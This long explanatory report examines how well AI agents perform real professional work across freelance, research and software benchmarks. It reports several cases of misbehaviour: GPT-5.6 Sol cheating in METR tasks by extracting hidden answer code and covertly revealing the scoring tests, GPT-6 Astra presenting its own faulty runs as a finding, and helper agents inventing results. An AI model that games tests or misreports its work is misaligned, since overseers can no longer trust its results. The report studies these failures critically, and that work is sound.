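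The Center reports that the loop improves results but not by how much, and it has left the effect of larger budgets for future work, so it is unclear exactly how much of the rise from 4.17% to 15.8% came from the models. Brand and Burnham learned that agents already had more software and much more time when Opus 4.5 was tested, and it still scored only about 4%. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 later ran in the same scaffold with the same kind of critic, and Fable 5 passed nearly twice as many projects. Its budget was three times as large, but the Center chose both budgets so that most projects would finish without reaching the limit. The most likely explanation for most of that gap is that Fable 5 is the better model.

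The jump to Fable 5.2 is harder to interpret. Welingelichte Kringen mentions a limit of 24 hours and a budget for each project, but not the size of the budget. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, lower than for Fable 5.1, so the same budget would pay for more rounds of revision. But the lower price is unlikely to explain why Fable 5.2 passed 56 more projects than Fable 5.1, which passed 43.

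If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every project, each acceptable deliverable would have cost about $950, well above the average freelance price of $633. The actual cost was lower because most runs stopped before the limit, but this estimate leaves out the cost of paying someone to find the one deliverable in six that is good enough.

### How the 2025 agents failed

Mazeika and colleagues classified the failures in roughly 400 evaluations of the first agents. A deliverable could have several faults, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

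| Fault | Share of deliverables | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Child-like drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video of eight seconds instead of eight minutes |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that changes from one 3D view to the next |

These shares describe agents from 2025, although Scale Labs' page still listed them in July 2026 alongside the scores of much newer models. The mix of failures has probably changed since then. A critic that opens every file should detect an empty file or a missing video more easily than a badly designed ring, so poor quality and inconsistency may now account for more of the failures.

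The first agents tested succeeded mainly at sound effects and audio editing, logos and adverts, written reports, and code for interactive charts. Mazeika and colleagues think many failures arose because agents could not verify their own work, especially when that meant walking through a building model or playing a game. The projects that Manus passed were worth $1,720 in total, or about $287 each, less than half the average for the index.

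### Longer jobs were not harder

When the Center for AI Safety grouped Remote Labor Index projects by how long the professional had taken, agents' success rates were flat or rose slightly with length. The formula p^n predicts a decline, since a longer job should have more steps that can go wrong, and researchers who measure time horizons rely on a similar decline in software tasks.

This is probably because the hours a person needs are a poor measure of how many difficult steps an agent faces. A skilled musician can transcribe a short piece quickly, but the agents could not do it at all. A digital illustration that takes a person hours might take a model minutes. Brand and Burnham concluded from the public projects that much of the time goes into fiddly details. For example, the freelancer who made the 3D model and five animations of a pair of earbuds reported 60 hours.

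Length may still matter within one kind of work. If many of the short projects are ones that agents can't do for other reasons, the overall curve can be flat even though a long animation is harder than a short one. The evidence is also thin, since the professionals estimated their own hours, 16% of the projects have no time recorded, and the three models tested in July had only 73 successes in total. But it is enough to rule out a policy of letting an agent do the short jobs alone and supervising the long ones.

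### An automated grader that was too generous

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with the AI judge that accepted too much of GPT-5.5's work. The Center calibrated the judge on four older agents. People had accepted 3.3% of these agents' deliverables overall, so the Center adjusted a single threshold until the judge also accepted about 3%.

It then tried the judge on two newer models. People had accepted 6.25% of GPT-5.5's work, but the judge accepted 17.9%, or 2.9 times as much. For Opus 4.8, people had accepted 8.33% and the judge accepted 18.8%, or 2.3 times as much. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar results.

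The calibration went wrong because it matched the total number of acceptances but not the individual decisions. In an invented example, 33 out of 1,000 older deliverables are good, and the judge accepts 17 of them plus 16 bad ones. Its total is right, but almost half of its acceptances are mistakes. A newer agent then produces 63 good deliverables and 937 bad ones, but the bad ones look much more professional. If the judge still accepts half of the good deliverables but now also accepts 16% of the bad ones, it accepts about 180 in total, or 18%. This produces an error of the size the Center found.

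The judge did rank the models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean an identical order), and it placed both newer models well above the older ones. A company could use such a judge to decide which of several agents to try first, but not to approve work that nobody else will see. The judge accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects, while the human evaluators accepted 15. Even if the judge accepted all 15 of those, it also accepted about 28 that a client would have sent back.

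The critic in the worker-critic loop is a similar kind of agent to the worker and will probably miss some of the same faults. The worker still benefits from every real fault the critic finds, but the critic's approval is weak evidence that the work is finished.

### Agents' Last Exam

An ordinary program can replace an AI judge when a task has an answer the program can check. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark co-led by a group at the University of California, Berkeley, works this way. *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, published by Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, covers 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries. The tasks include laying out a circuit board and working out legal fees from a billing register. A program compares each result with a hidden reference.

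In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led version 1.1, completing 45.9% of the tasks in full. Its average score with partial credit was 77.4%, so much of its failed work must have been partly right. Partly correct work is useful to a colleague who will finish the job, but much less useful if nobody checks it. With only 122 tasks, the pass rate has a sampling error of about nine points either way, so the order of the leading models is uncertain.

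Opus 5.5 passed 43.4% of these tasks and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%, about twice their scores on the Remote Labor Index. This does not show that either model is twice as good at one kind of work as at the other, because the two benchmarks differ in their tasks, scaffolds and standards. For example, a program can check whether a legal fee is correct to the cent, but not whether a client would like a ring. The organisers replace the public tasks about every six months, so scores from different versions do not form a single series.

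### Work the index leaves out

The Remote Labor Index covers only some kinds of remote work, so a score of 41.3% does not mean that an agent can do 41.3% of all remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that involve talking to clients, working in a team or testing a client's live systems. They also left out open-ended contracts and work whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation. These exclusions probably make the index easier than the whole market. But the researchers also dropped content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, and this makes the index harder.

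Agents on the index had no contact with clients, which affects the result in two ways. The first agents had instructions not to ask questions, so the index did not test whether they would notice an ambiguous brief and ask about it. Agents also could not correct a draft after a client's comments, as a freelancer can. An agent whose only fault is a robotic voice-over fails on the index but might pass after one round of comments.

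Brand and Burnham's main objection to the index, which they also make to GDPval, is that the files contain only what the agent needs. By contrast, APEX-Agents, a benchmark for investment banking, consulting and corporate law, surrounds each task with duplicate files and unrelated, half-finished projects. The best score on it in February 2026 was 30%. Brand and Burnham can't say how realistic this artificial clutter is, but they think it makes for a better test of whether an agent could start working in an unfamiliar office.

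They accept that a clean brief is more realistic for freelancers, who usually know little about a client's business. Someone who only wants two Halloween adverts can therefore take the index at close to face value, provided they check the finished adverts. An employer should be more cautious, because employees rarely get such a brief. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test closer to an employer's situation, using tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and reports that neither Fable 5.2 nor any of five other models met the organisation's standard for an employee.

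## Research work judged by the people who do it

Epoch AI's staff plan studies, run experiments, design charts and write about the results. In October 2026, Epoch published *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a test of whether agents could do this work to the standard it expects of its employees. The test covered six leading models and five categories of task. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Even so, Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

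Epoch's tests, called Automation Reports, use tasks that its staff do regularly. Each task has a rubric that lists the points on which Epoch would evaluate an employee, and a score of 100% means that Epoch would be content to hand the task over. People graded the results by hand against Epoch's own standards, according to Epoch AI's page *Kelly Hong*, which lists the lead researcher's work. The agents had to gather context and use tools, as the staff do. This answers a criticism Burnham had helped make of GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which give agents only the files they need. *Researcher, Evaluations*, Epoch AI's advert for a job designing such tests, emphasizes messy office work rather than scientific knowledge or programming.

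### Why 65% of a rubric can mean no finished work

Readers can easily mistake 65% for a success rate. Suppose three agents each do 20 tasks. Each task has a rubric of 20 equally weighted items, and the employer can use only work that meets all 20 items.

| Agent | Rubric items met | Average score | Usable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 of 20 on every task | 65% | 0 of 20 |
| B | All 20 on ten tasks, 6 of 20 on the other ten | 65% | 10 of 20 |
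| C | All 20 on thirteen tasks, none on the other seven | 65% | 13 of 20 |

Under these rules the success rate can be anything from zero up to the average score. Epoch judged its agents to be like A. An employer might well prefer B, because its failures are bad enough to notice quickly, while someone has to check everything A produces to find the seven faults.

A manager also can't tell from a score of 65% how much work is left, because some items take much longer than others. Suppose an agent's research plan meets 13 simple requirements, such as listing earlier studies, that would each take an employee ten minutes. It misses seven that would each take two hours, such as finding a comparison that could settle the question. The agent has then done only about 13% of the work, measured by time. Hong and colleagues saw signs of this, since agents generated promising research directions but struggled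 to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out. If the seven missing items were instead five-minute repairs, the agent would have done more than 65% of the work.

### A faulty experiment and a crowded chart

For one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to test other language models in a pilot experiment, a small trial to check whether a method works before the full study. Whoever runs such a test limits how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model may use, and a model that reasons at length can reach the limit before it answers. Astra set the limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

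The mistake could badly distort a study. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly when it has room to finish, and 22% of its runs stop early regardless of the question, its measured accuracy falls to about 55%. The mistake could also distort comparisons between models, because those that reason longest would lose the most answers. A researcher who opened some of the empty runs would probably have seen that they ended at the limit, and could have raised it and rerun them. Someone who read only Astra's write-up would have had little reason to suspect a mistake, because the figure was precise and the conclusion plausible.

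A rubric can also understate this kind of fault. A grader could give Astra credit for running the experiment, counting the failures and reporting them, even though the study would be useless until somebody repeated it.

Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of the house style and asked it to design a graphic. It produced a cluttered graph with too much information to communicate anything well, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. Hong and colleagues found more generally that agents did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement or for picking up a pattern from examples.

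### The task that Epoch removed

Hong and colleagues took a basic chart-making task out of Epoch's evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this task in its daily work.

If Epoch removes the tasks that agents can do, agents will tend to fail the ones that remain, no matter how much other work they have taken over. If basic charts had counted as a sixth category with full marks, an average of 65% would have risen to about 71%. Agents failed every remaining task, but that result is a poor guide to what share of Epoch's work they can do.

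Newer models have not yet changed this conclusion. GPT-6.2 Astra was among the six models that fell short of Epoch's employee standard in November. Two of those six top Epoch's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra sets a new quality bar for complex professional work, and reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam. These accounts are compatible, since the best available model can still produce work that an employer has to correct.

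### Anson Ho's attempt to automate his own job

The Automation Reports grew out of a smaller trial that Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, describes in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026). In February 2026 he picked three tasks that he or his colleagues had already done, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get an agent to do it. He judged each result only by whether he would use it in practice, without a rubric, and all three attempts failed.

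| Task | What the agent produced | When Ho expected an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web page for an economic model with over 40 parameters | Claude Code made a working page, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the original's | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied survey results | Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a readable draft with many inaccuracies and unsupported explanations | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
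| Copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to one site, but invented the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

Ho tried to repair Claude's piece with two rounds of feedback, about forty comments in all. Claude added the missing graphs and links, but new problems appeared, and in the end Ho thought it would be easier to rewrite the piece from scratch. Comments from clients may sometimes rescue a rejected freelance project, but they weren't enough in this case.

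Copying the article, which takes Ho about two hours, was the dullest of the three jobs and the one that alarmed him most. Every earlier mistake had been in a draft he could throw away, but at one point the agent's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the post, with its garbled footnotes, to more than ten thousand subscribers. The post was not sent, and Ho stepped in.

Ho tried each task only once, with models that are now several generations old, and says he could have done much more to help them. The results are still useful because he knew what the finished work should look like. He also found that a task's difficulty for him did not match its difficulty for an agent. He finds article writing easier than the web page, but expected it to take longer to automate. A manager who gives agents the jobs her staff find easy could therefore choose the wrong ones.

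### Two research papers and the authors who rejected them

Ho's tasks take a person a few hours or days. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two research papers that had each taken months. The original authors had submitted the papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made them public, so the agents could not look up the findings. The same authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation.

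One question was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was about building a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data of a different kind. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, with $3,000 of model usage, graphics processors for experiments and full web access. It had six days for each paper, including a one-day extension.

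The agents did the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and checks, and compiled complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, the agent traced the crashes to a missing directory and fixed the problem. The researchers had to repair one bug in OpenClaw itself, and they later asked for a more readable draft. The agents did better than most collaborators had expected, as nine of the eleven had predicted before the runs that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

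Both papers failed as research. On a scale from 1 to 6, the author who reviewed the personas paper gave it a 2 (reject), and the author who reviewed the detector paper gave it a 1 (strong reject). They criticised the choice of data and experiments, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and writing that was very hard to understand.

The logs show where the agents went wrong. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent discarded six approaches in the first fourteen hours, based on small tests that could not have ruled them out. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Astra made a similar mistake in Epoch's pilot experiment. In each case, the agent attributed a result to what it was testing when the cause was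 a weakness in its own test.

Each agent could send drafts to a reviewing agent, which saw only the finished paper and a reviewing form, and to three outside AI reviewing tools. The reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, and its reviews contained many of the objections that the human experts later raised. But these objections appeared in long lists beside minor complaints, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. One agent declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. Criticism is not enough unless someone recognises which objections require starting again.

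Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or faked results. Helper agents did invent or misreport results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five. The finished papers were honest accounts of poorly chosen experiments, so a supervisor who looked only for fabrication would have missed the main problem. Both papers also ran past the nine-page limit onto a tenth page, which would have disqualified them before review.

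Two papers are a small sample. The setup may also have encouraged weak results, because the agent had to submit a paper and could not report that it had failed to answer the question. The researchers repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to check whether OpenClaw had limited the agent. That agent found better data, but its experiments were again too small and contributed nothing new. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. The results are a few model generations old, and the team could not test the strongest Anthropic model of the time because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

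### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has reported much more success with agents in its own research. In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

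OpenAI's definition of an intern is compatible with what Kirgis and colleagues found. Under that definition, people make the kinds of decisions that the agents in the study made badly, and agents do work closer to the engineering that those agents did well. An intern in this sense can save a researcher a lot of time without being able to run a project.

OpenAI also measured how often researchers stepped in. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. So if 60 of every 100 such tasks succeeded, fewer than 30 did so without intervention. An intervention doesn't necessarily mean the agent made a mistake, since the researcher may have changed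 her mind.

OpenAI says success rates generally rose between January and July. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam looked at the company's chart and described performance on these real research tasks as flat.

In its November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the rate at which agents succeeded on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may come from a change in the tasks, since researchers may have given agents different work as the agents improved. The Russian technology site iXBT repeats this caution in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

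Success rates also varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded alone at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. A research manager could use these figures to decide where to try looser supervision first, though agents still failed to complete about one in five monitoring tasks alone. Failures may also be hard to spot. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to fix.

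### Do insiders grade by house taste?

Most of these verdicts come from people judging their own kind of work, and they may prefer work that resembles theirs. Epoch compared Fable 5.1's graph with one by Epoch's own designer. Ho asked whether he liked an article he had already written himself. The reviewers for Kirgis and colleagues had spent months on a particular answer to the question, and they knew that an AI had written the paper they were reviewing. Some members of the core team have also said publicly that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely to come soon, and they say this could have affected how they designed the study and interpreted the results.

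The reviewers' taste can't explain most of the failures, though. Anyone can check that 22% of runs returned no answer, that a footnote is invented, or that a paper is a page too long. The reviewers also didn't dismiss everything that differed from their own work. They found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and praised the literature reviews, and one gave his paper three out of four for originality. AI reviewers that had never seen the original papers raised many of the same objections, but this is weak support because they might have rejected any paper.

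Outside reviewers might not have been more reliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. That much disagreement matters more for a borderline paper than for scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 from confident reviewers.

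Insiders can also judge the agents' work too generously. OpenAI sells the agents whose success it measures, and its classifier may accept work that a careful researcher would send back, as the AI judge for the Remote Labor Index did.

The objection is strongest for Epoch's graph, which another organisation might have published, so a score of 65% by Epoch's standards may not hold elsewhere. It matters less for Epoch's own decision, since a new designer would have to satisfy the same colleagues. An employer building a test from its own tasks can reduce the problem by mixing the agent's work with employees' first drafts, removing the names and asking the usual reviewers to grade them all. Colleagues revise one another's drafts too, and Ho says his colleagues revise his. If the reviewers sent back eight in ten of the employees' drafts, a verdict of "rejected or revised" on all of the agent's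 work would count against it much less than if they sent back one in ten.

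## Software tasks: length, passing tests and usable code

Epoch AI's staff had to read an agent's report to judge it, but a computer can check software by running it and comparing what it does with what it should do. This makes software the easiest kind of professional work to measure, and it helps explain why agents are strongest there. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can check the answers. But code can pass every test and still not be good enough to keep.

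### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit, estimates how long a software task can be before an agent becomes more likely to fail than to succeed. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated this limit at about 110 minutes for OpenAI's model o3, and found that the limit for leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the four-step method.

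1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. METR runs the agent six times on each task. A program scores the runs, and people check any that look like cheating.
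3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's successes and failures. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same increase as going from ten to twenty.
4. METR reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

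where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and k is a number that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 1/(1 + 1), or one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on any one task can be very different. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Identifying which tasks fall into each group requires repeated runs.

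### One model at 50% and at 80%

In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate, but only 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. Taking the 50% horizon as exactly 16 hours gives a k of about 0.84, which can be put into the formula to find the task lengths for higher success rates.

| Required success rate | Longest task | Basis |
|---|---|---|
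| 50% | 16 hours or more | METR |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes | METR |
| 90% | about 70 minutes | calculated from the two figures above |
| 95% | about 30 minutes | calculated |
| 99% | about 4 minutes | calculated |

The calculated rows are only a rough guide. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. If the true 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours and the 80% figure is right, the curve is flatter and the last three lengths are even shorter. The estimates suggest that an employer who can tolerate one failure in twenty should consider tasks of about half an hour, even though the 50% horizon is two working days. They apply only to software tasks like METR's, since freelance projects showed no such link between the hours a human needs and the agent's success.

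### Too few long tasks

The estimates for the best models are very uncertain because METR has few tasks long enough that these models fail them. Time Horizon 1.1, the task set METR introduced in January, has 228 tasks (METR, 2026). Of these, 31 should take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on this set, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes on the old set and 214 on the new one.

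Estimates of the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50% become less certain as models improve. To make these estimates, METR needs tasks that the agent can do and harder ones that it usually can't. If the agent completes most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of failures. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable on this set of tasks.

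Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people on contrived tasks, and finds it hard to say what we can learn from the benchmark at all. METR itself lists many ways in which its tasks are unrealistic, including that they rarely involve other agents, scarce resources or mistakes that can't be undone. These are good reasons not to use the time horizon to predict how an agent will do in an office. But Witkin goes too far, because the January figures rise from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. Even if the human times were wrong by a factor of three, that would not explain a ninetyfold increase between models tested on the same tasks.

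### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same basic scaffold. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score.

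METR then had to decide how to count those runs. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cases of cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those runs are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. Because the curve is so flat, these rates lead to very different horizons. The second column of the table gives these horizons, calculated with the same k as for Mythos Preview, and the third gives METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

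| How cheating counts | Horizon in the invented example | Horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 6 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 16 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | 44 hours | over 270 hours | not given |

Excluding the runs also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

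METR normally counts cheating as failure. That is also the right choice for an employer, because a program that copies the expected answer in a test will not solve a customer's problem. The 11.3-hour figure may still understate what the model could do without cheating, since it might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on. METR says that none of the three numbers is a robust measurement, and that the wording of prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

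### The November update and everyday work

On 20 November 2026, METR released a new version of its measurements, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

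The agents did much worse at tasks that required judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results fit what happened when agents chose their own experiments in research projects.

Even within an AI company, agents with a long horizon may be unable to do many shorter jobs alone. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and its curve has the same shape as Mythos Preview's, it should succeed at about 90% of three-hour tasks. Yet by OpenAI's estimate, in October its agents completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives a rate of 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests its models.

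In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam converts such company data into 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He compares both figures with horizons of several hours that he extrapolates from an index of general capability, and concludes that the well-known charts badly mislead people about real work.

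Part of this gap comes from different ways of measuring a task. METR's human testers are new to each project, and Naam notes that an expert who knows the field might be up to ten times as fast. A three-hour task by METR's measure could therefore take one of OpenAI's engineers twenty minutes. Even a tenfold difference would not explain the whole gap, which Naam puts at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. The rest probably reflects unclear requests, unfamiliar code and results that no program can check. A manager can't safely conclude from a week-long horizon that an agent can be left alone with an afternoon's work.

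### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Time horizons are based on automatic scoring, so their value as a guide to useful work depends on whether work that passes is usable. METR first examined this in 2025, when its staff reviewed one model's code for 18 tasks whose original human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average. METR reports that agents performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did.

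Its next study used a larger sample and outside reviewers. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. According to Epoch AI, the agent receives the code as it was before the problem was fixed, along with a description of the problem written by users or developers. It must then write a patch, a set of changes to the code. One group of tests checks that the patch fixes the problem, and another checks that everything that worked before still works.

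METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes become part of a project, from three of the 12 projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five models, released between mid-2024 and September 2025, had written for 95 problems. Of these patches, 265 had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. They were not told which patches were written by humans and which by models.

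The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. Since all of these had once been good enough, METR used 68% as the highest rate any model could be expected to reach. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted score would be 34/68, or 50%. The models' scores were 35 percentage points lower under human review than under automatic tests before this adjustment, and still 24 points lower after it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the automatic tests.

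Some rejections were about style, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. In more serious cases, the patch did not solve the problem or broke something else that the tests did not cover. The tasks were small, as the human solutions changed about 17 lines on average. A company that automatically accepted every patch that passed its tests would have accepted all of these faults.

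The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while human developers can usually revise a patch after comments, and the human patches in the study had already been through that process. It also favored the agents because maintainers were told to ignore missing tests, which they would normally expect a developer to write. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems and does not claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rejection rate may well be lower for current agents. METR found weak evidence that scores under human review were rising more slowly than test scores, but the result depended on which models it included.

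### Strict tests and leaked answers

The tests in that study were too lenient, but tests can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of these problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems were flawed, but in September 2026 it rated the benchmark "Flawed".

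In METR's study, maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This seems to contradict OpenAI's audit, but the sample is so small that the true rate could be as high as 19%. METR also took its problems from only three projects, while OpenAI picked problems that models kept failing.

OpenAI found the same kind of fault in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built from similar material. Developers originally wrote many of the tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers that the agent never sees. Suppose a user asks for a program to report an error when someone enters a negative price. The developer's patch shows the message "Price must be positive", and the test checks for those exact words. An agent whose patch shows "Negative prices are not allowed" has solved the problem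 but fails the test.

Strict tests like this make agents look less able than they are, but leaked problems inflate their scores. OpenAI's February audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the SWE-bench Verified problems, so they could reproduce solutions they might not have been able to work out.

These two errors do not simply cancel out. Suppose an agent can really solve 70% of problems, and 16 of the 100 problems in a benchmark have tests that accept only the original developer's wording. An agent that has never seen the answers fails those 16 and solves 70% of the rest, scoring about 59. If it has memorised the answers to those 16, it scores about 75. Its ability is the same in both cases, but the first score is too low and the second too high. A strict test can therefore reward memory more than skill, and a small difference between two models on such a benchmark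 is weak evidence of which one writes better code.

### The port of Bun

The best evidence that agents can do very large software jobs comes from a port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Porting Bun meant rewriting it in another programming language so that it did the same things as before. In July 2026, agents completed a port of 535,496 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

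That is about 48,700 lines a day. The engineer would have had to read 1.7 lines every second, without a break, to read them all in an eight-hour day, so close supervision was impossible. Most of the checking had to be automatic, and a port is unusually well suited to automatic checking.

The old program already shows what the new one should do, so nobody has to interpret a vague request. Anyone can give both versions the same input and compare the results. Bun also had a large collection of tests before the port began. Most are written in JavaScript or TypeScript, so they can run on the new version unchanged. Having existing tests helps because an agent that misunderstands a feature will often write a test with the same misunderstanding, and the test will then pass. A port can also be divided into parts that each have a counterpart in the old code, so a failed comparison gives the agents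 a good idea of where to look.

The work of porting Bun can be divided, which is also why the port does not show that agents have a time horizon of several years. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. Porting Bun is harder than solving separate problems because its parts have to work together, but the work is much easier to split up than designing such a program from scratch.

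New code that matches the old program in tests may still be hard for people to maintain, as many of the patches in METR's study would have been. It may also behave differently in situations that no test covers, and some of those differences could be security holes. Even so, the port shows that agents can do a huge amount of work without anyone reading most of it when there is a reliable way to check the result. A company replacing an old payroll program could set up a similar check by running both versions on several years of past data and comparing every payslip. That check would not cover a new bonus scheme that the old program had never handled.

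## The same task run many times

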